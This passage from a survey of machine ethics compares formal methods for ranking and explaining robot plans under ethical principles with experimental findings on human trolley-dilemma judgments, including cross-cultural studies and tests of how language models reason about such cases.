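*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also ranks plans, but expresses values in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". "Anna is never hurt" can therefore be a value, and a plan that hurts her and then heals her violates it even if the model keeps no permanent record of the injury. The paper calls a case a moral conflict if no plan satisfies every value.

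The modeller ranks the values in levels, and a lower level matters only if the higher ones leave a tie. The agent's goals form a level of their own, which the modeller can move up or down. In one example, a hospital robot carrying blood finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, followed by never annoying anyone. If its goals of arriving, and arriving without delay, come last, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the modeller can place the goals above not annoying anyone, and the robot then uses the horn, except near the theatre.

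Grandi and colleagues call the position of the goals the agent's "degree of morality", so by their measure the robot becomes less moral when it hurries to help a patient. A modeller could avoid this odd result by making the patient's survival a value in its own right.

The position of the goals can lead this method to a different plan than Dennis and colleagues' agent would choose. Suppose a robot has to bring Ben a newspaper. It will knock Anna over if it goes through the hall and break a vase if it goes through the kitchen.

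| Course of action | Anna never hurt | Vase never broken | Newspaper delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| go through the hall | no | yes | yes |
| go through the kitchen | yes | no | yes |
| stay where it is | yes | yes | no |

Both methods rank hurting Anna as worse than breaking the vase. In Dennis and colleagues' system, the planner supplies only plans meant to achieve the current goal, so the robot compares the two routes and goes through the kitchen. Under Grandi and colleagues' method, if the modeller ranks the goal last, the robot stays where it is, because staying violates no value. If the modeller ranks the goal above protecting the vase, the robot goes through the kitchen. Staying put seems right for a newspaper but wrong for medicine that Ben needs urgently, so the modeller has to decide how important each errand is.

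A ranking can also fail to identify a single best plan. Suppose a third route breaks a lamp and a mirror, and the values protecting the lamp, the mirror and the vase are all on the same level. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare plans within a level. The first counts the values each plan satisfies, which favours the route that breaks only the vase. The second ranks one plan above another only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. Neither route then ranks above the other, because each spares something the other breaks. The result of counting depends on how the modeller divides up the values. If "no glass is broken" replaced the separate values for the lamp and the mirror, the two routes would tie.

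Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, also count violations at each level, but their program reports ties instead of breaking them arbitrarily, so that a person can decide or add another value. The program also allows hard rules. It rejects any action that breaks one if some alternative breaks none, and it reports cases where every action breaks at least one.

Grandi and colleagues' method compares two given plans quickly. Deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so a robot may be unable to confirm that it has found the best one. Detecting a moral conflict is also PSPACE-complete.

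### Explaining a verdict to a user

A user who disagrees with a verdict needs to know what produced it. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney extract reasons from the same logical formula that gives the verdict. Krarup and colleagues extend this to plans. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of true facts that guarantees the verdict. A *necessary reason* is a smallest set that includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason.

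Under double effect, there are two objections to the push, that it has negative value and that it uses the man's death. Each is a sufficient reason, and the necessary reason combines them. Under the do-no-harm principle, the only sufficient reason against pulling the lever combines the facts that the man's death is bad and that the plan causes it. Removing either fact would change the verdict, so each is a necessary reason by itself. Krarup and colleagues' program reports the fact that the plan causes the death, which is more useful because the agent can avoid causing a death but can't stop it from being bad.

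Users may also ask why the robot chose one plan rather than another. To answer, the program adds the user's suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint and looks for a plan that satisfies both the suggestion and the chosen principle. If there isn't one, it drops the principle, finds a plan that follows the suggestion, and explains why that plan violates the principle. For example, a railway worker asks why he should leave the lever alone rather than pull it. The program's explanation is that he would cause one person's death by pulling it, but would not cause the five deaths by leaving it alone.

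The user can then choose another principle and ask again. When the worker switches to utilitarianism, the program replies that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism. Both statements are true, but each tests a different plan under a different principle. The answer leaves out that utilitarianism forbids refraining and do-no-harm forbids pulling. Giving both principles' verdicts on both plans would make the conflict clear.

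### Whether the explanations help

Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations in an online study. They recruited 300 people and kept 245 after excluding those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read about the switch case and saw a robot's verdict with one of six explanations. Each explanation used the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle, and either covered only pulling the lever or contrasted it with refraining. Participants then read about the footbridge case and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

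The principle behind the explanation strongly affected these predictions (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the others. The most informative comparison is between the deontological and utilitarian explanations that covered only pulling. These two groups made different predictions about the footbridge (p < 0.0001), and only the stated reason could have caused the difference, because both had read that pulling the lever was permissible.

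Explanations that contrasted the two options had no significant advantage. The largest differences had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07, and one was in the wrong direction. People who read the contrastive deontological explanation were somewhat more inclined to think the robot would permit neither option, although the deontological test permits refraining. Krarup and colleagues suggest that readers may draw the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

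The study covered simple principles and one pair of dilemmas. Participants also learned only from the deontological explanation that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so they had to assume that the robot's designers regarded pushing a man as bad. If the designers had given pushing a value of 0, someone who understood the principle perfectly would still have made the wrong prediction. To predict a robot's verdicts, users need to know the values in its model as well as its principle.

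## Whether the tests match human moral judgment

A test can be right or wrong regardless of whether most people agree with its verdicts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes descriptive morality, or how people do judge, from prescriptive morality, or what they should do. An experiment can show that most people think it is wrong to push someone off the footbridge, but that result alone cannot show that pushing is wrong.

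People who write formal tests still have reasons to care whether the tests match human judgment. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) explain that they draw on moral psychology because they want the HERA software's reasoning to align with human reasoning. Feltz and May (2017) point out in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* that philosophers commonly defend double effect on the ground that it explains firm intuitions about cases. That defence fails if people don't distinguish harm used as a means from harm as a side effect.

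### Action, means and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked 332 visitors to a website to rate 30 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, each varying a single factor. In four of them, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into its path.
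- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge into its path.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling into its path, but lets him fall.
- Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there.

Frank and Evan differ only in physical contact, Evan and Jeff in whether the agent acts, and Evan and Dennis in whether the harm is a means. The table gives the difference in ratings for each factor and the share of justifications that could account for it. Cushman and colleagues collected the justifications by showing people pairs of cases they had rated differently.

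| Factor that made a story worse | Boxcar pair | Average of six pairs | Adequate justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| acting rather than allowing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 81% |
| means rather than side effect | 0.50 | 0.46 | 32% |
| contact rather than no contact | 1.07 | 0.47 | 60% |

Seventeen of the 18 differences were statistically significant. The difference for harm used as a means is real but small, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Two stories half a point apart may both count as permissible, whereas a test for such harm should forbid Evan's plan and permit Dennis's.

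None of the formal tests includes physical contact as a factor. But the deontological test forbids Frank's push and permits Evan's lever pull when it uses the values that Lindner and colleagues give to those actions. A modeller may therefore build contact into the values unintentionally. People could usually name contact as the reason for their ratings, but they were relatively unwilling to endorse it as morally valid. A program that matched their ratings exactly would rely on a factor that many of them did not endorse.

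### Switch, loop and footbridge

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked roughly 5,000 website visitors yes-or-no questions about permissibility. They compared only each person's first answer, so that earlier stories could not affect it. Two of their cases isolate the use of harm as a means. In the loop case, the man's body stops the train. In the other, the track is the same but a heavy object behind the man would stop the train anyway, so his death is a side effect.

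The next table compares the answers with the formal verdicts. The 2019 version of the means test removes only the effects of the agent's own actions. The broader version also removes the trolley's effects and counts being hit as a harm.

| Case | People who permit it | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Means test, 2019 | Means test, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn the train onto a side track | 89% | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
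| loop, with the object behind the man | 72% | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
| loop, where the man stops the train | 56% | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |
| push the man off the footbridge | 11% | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The two loop cases differ by 16 percentage points, while turning the train and pushing the man differ by 78. The means distinction alone cannot explain the larger gap, because pushing also involves physical contact and creates a new threat.

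The 2019 means test matches the majority judgment in all four cases, but it permits the loop case only because the trolley does the killing. The broader version correctly recognises that the plan uses the man as a means and forbids it, whereas 56 per cent of respondents permitted it.

People also had trouble defending the distinction between means and side effects. When people saw both loop cases in one session, only 5.8 per cent judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues therefore contacted people again, on average 20 weeks later, and showed them the case they had not yet seen. Of the 207 who replied, 33 per cent permitted harm as a side effect but forbade it as a means. Only 23 of their justifications were clear enough to use, and only three of those identified a factual difference that could explain the two answers.

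The figure for a single session may be low because people overlooked the difference between the almost identical stories, as Hauser and colleagues suppose. Or people may have noticed the difference and decided, with both cases in front of them, that it didn't matter. That would weaken a defence of double effect that relies on intuition.

### How much of the effect is due to contact

Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They divided the studies by design and then by whether the means case involved personal contact that the side-effect case lacked. The first two rows below give the difference between judgments of the two cases in standard deviations. The third gives an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference.

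| Type of study | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| each person rates both kinds of case on a scale | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| different people rate each kind on a scale | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| people choose between answers such as permissible and impermissible | about 7.2 | 2.18 |

The paper prints an odds ratio of 19.48 with contact. This comes from a log odds ratio of 2.97, which lies outside the reported confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. The 7.2 in the table comes from a log odds ratio of 1.97, which fits both the interval and the reported test statistic.

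Without contact, the effect is a third to two-fifths as large. (For the last row, this compares the logarithms.) Contact therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths or more of the apparent effect of means. This estimate compares different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. The remaining effect is small enough for individual experiments to miss. Two of the studies found no difference between the loop cases. In one, 89 per cent of participants permitted both, and in the other, 77 per cent did.

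Both factors also mattered in later experiments. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. In Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries, people found a sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. The researchers also tested whether force matters more when the harm is a means. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For the trolley stories it was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern, so only the Western result was conclusive. Their strict criteria excluded 80.6 per cent of participants, most often for already knowing such dilemmas. With those people included, the Southern result was also conclusive.

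*To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) retested some trolley stories by the philosopher Peter Railton that involve neither levers nor pushing. In one, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will misread the signal, step onto the track and die. In another, you can beckon a large man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Railton had found that people endorse waving but not beckoning. McHugh and colleagues identified a confound in his study, repeated the study with better controls, and found that both personal force and the use of harm as a means influenced judgments.

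Feltz and May consider several explanations. Contact might only help people notice that a harm is a means, just as opening our eyes helps us see that something is red without making it red. In that case the formal test has picked out the right factor. Or people may react to a typical act of violence, in which someone deliberately and personally uses force on a victim, and the means condition captures only part of this. Or half of us may draw the distinction strongly and the other half not at all, which would also produce a modest average. We cannot tell from the meta-analysis which explanation is right, and a test designed to imitate people's judgments would be different under each.

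### Judgments in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a popular website. On average across countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. In every country, support was highest for the switch, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge.

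A narrow majority supported the push, which only 11 per cent had permitted in the study by Hauser and colleagues. The utilitarian test matches the majority view in this sample in all three cases, but the double-effect test does not match it in the footbridge case. The samples differ, since about a third of these participants were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people have become more willing to accept such sacrifices over recent decades. They also asked what the man in the story *should* do, which invites people to pick an option and gives them no way to say that pulling the lever is permissible but not required.

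The order of the cases is much better evidence than the majorities because it holds across countries. Awad and colleagues think it reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this claim. Even if they are right, a judgment that people share everywhere could still be mistaken.

Support for the sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. It was higher where people can easily form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which harms them more in places where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation comes from what it is safe to think or admit, which has no bearing on whether the sacrifice is permissible.

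### Predicting judgments from the structure of a case

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, argues that people judge such cases with an unconscious moral grammar, much as they recognise a correct sentence without being able to state the rules. Kuhnert and colleagues summarise two of his rules. One prohibits intentional battery (the legal term for harmful contact with a person) as a means. The other applies the principle of double effect to battery that is a side effect. Mikhail's version of the principle requires that the good effects outweigh the bad and that there is no morally preferable alternative. The five-part test for plans lacks the second requirement.

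Defining the harm as battery rather than death helps with the problem of closeness, because the trolley's collision with the heavy man is a battery whether or not it kills him. The rule therefore forbids the push even when a modeller records his position and his death separately, as long as the model includes the collision.

A moral grammar would explain why people judge consistently but cannot justify their judgments. It gives less support to the rules themselves, because an act does not become permissible when most people accept it, in the way that a sentence is grammatical because competent speakers accept it.

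Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that predicts how strongly people will approve of an agent's choice. It starts from a diagram of the agent's choices, their effects and the value of each effect to her. The model counts an outcome as intended if removing it from the diagram would change her best choice. In the switch case, she would still pull the lever if the man on the side track were not there, so she does not intend to hit or kill him. In the loop case, she intends the trolley to hit him, because otherwise it would go on to kill the five, but she does not intend his death. This model lets the agent choose again, whereas Lindner and colleagues' test keeps the plan fixed and checks whether it would still reach its goal.

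Since an observer rarely knows what an agent wants, the model estimates the probability *p* that she intended harm. It then combines this with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, *d*:

approval = 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*)).

Suppose she saves five people and one dies, so *d* = 4. Approval is about 0.80 if the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she meant harm, and about 0.31 if the chance is 50 per cent. Suspected intent to harm therefore lowers approval sharply but does not automatically rule the act out, whereas intending harm does in the double-effect test.

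Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, which placed one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on the tracks. Their model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. The fit is close, but the model had five adjustable parameters, and none of the 11 versions used harm as a means. For the loop case, the model predicts only that people will approve less than in the switch case.

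The model also supports judging whole plans. Suppose a trolley is heading for one man, and the only side track has five people on it but branches again onto an empty track before reaching them. The agent pulls the first lever, meaning to pull the second. The first pull alone would send the trolley towards the five people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to take the second pull into account and judge the first permissible, but they did not test this.

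Kuhnert and colleagues studied how difficult the cases are, rather than which plans are permissible. They compared the switch case with one in which doctors can save a woman's unborn triplets only by giving her a treatment that kills her, and with the sinking boat case, in which the biggest passenger will drown even if the crew do not throw him overboard. Throwing him overboard leaves nobody worse off, whereas acting in the other two cases kills someone who would have lived. The do-no-harm test divides the cases the same way, permitting only the boat plan.

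They predicted that the boat decision would seem easier and asked 60 people which decision in each pair was harder if the aim was to save lives.

| Pair | Which people found harder |
|---|---|
| pregnancy or switch | pregnancy 30, switch 30 |
| pregnancy or boat | pregnancy 38, boat 22 |
| switch or boat | switch 44, boat 16 |

The last result is clear. The paper reports the middle one as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.052. The stories also differ in more than their structure, and Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with balanced materials and more participants. For now, this is modest evidence that people notice whether a victim was doomed anyway.

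### The Knobe effect

All these accounts assume that people first work out what the agent intended and then judge the act. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found evidence that the order may be reversed. In his best-known story, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to make money. He knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most people say he did not help it intentionally. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study on a large scale and found a bigger effect than the original.

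This threatens double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, their judgment about intention cannot explain their disapproval. A modeller who used such judgments to fill in the agent's intentions would be including the moral verdict in the test's inputs.

In reply, Feltz and May note that if people treated every bad side effect as intended, they should condemn both loop cases, but in the studies that found no difference, most people permitted both. Several experiments also show that people regard harm as less intentional when it is a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects influences nonmoral judgments, and that it seems to influence moral judgment through them. This supports the original order, at least partly.

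In the cases that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested, the death on the side track was always a side effect. Yet people were more likely to say that the agent pulled the lever *in order to* kill when at least as many people died as were saved, or when the victim was his brother. They may have answered this way because they disapproved of the action. They may also have inferred his intention from his choice, since someone who turns a trolley away from one stranger and towards five gives good reason to suspect that he wants the five dead. The model reproduces the pattern from that inference alone.

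The formal test for means is less exposed than a questionnaire to people's opinions of the agent, because whether the five would have lived if the man had not been hit depends only on the trolley and the tracks. But the modeller's moral views can still influence the description written beforehand. Someone who is sure that the push is wrong may find it natural to record "dead on the track" as a single fact, and this choice can determine the test's result.

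### Judging robots, and asking language models

Nearly all these experiments concern human agents, but formal tests are meant for machines. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgments of humans and robots in online experiments based on the switch case. People expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. A robot that followed a test based on what people permit a human bystander to do could therefore fail to act as they expect, particularly if the test treated pulling the lever as optional.

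*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models given trolley cases distinguished the lever case from the footbridge case much as people do. Since a model has no bodily aversion to pushing anyone, the paper attributes this to what the models learned from human descriptions of personal force, perhaps reinforced by safety training. But the two cases differ both in physical contact and in whether the victim is used as a means, so the result doesn't show which difference the models respond to.

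*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gave models more than 600 trolley scenarios and classified the reasons they offered. The models gave more deontological reasons when the options were balanced and more consequentialist reasons when they were not. This result does not isolate the means distinction either, because deontologists have many other reasons for refusing to sacrifice someone. The two loop cases would isolate it, but models have probably met them in training, so a fair test would need to use the same structure in an unfamiliar story.
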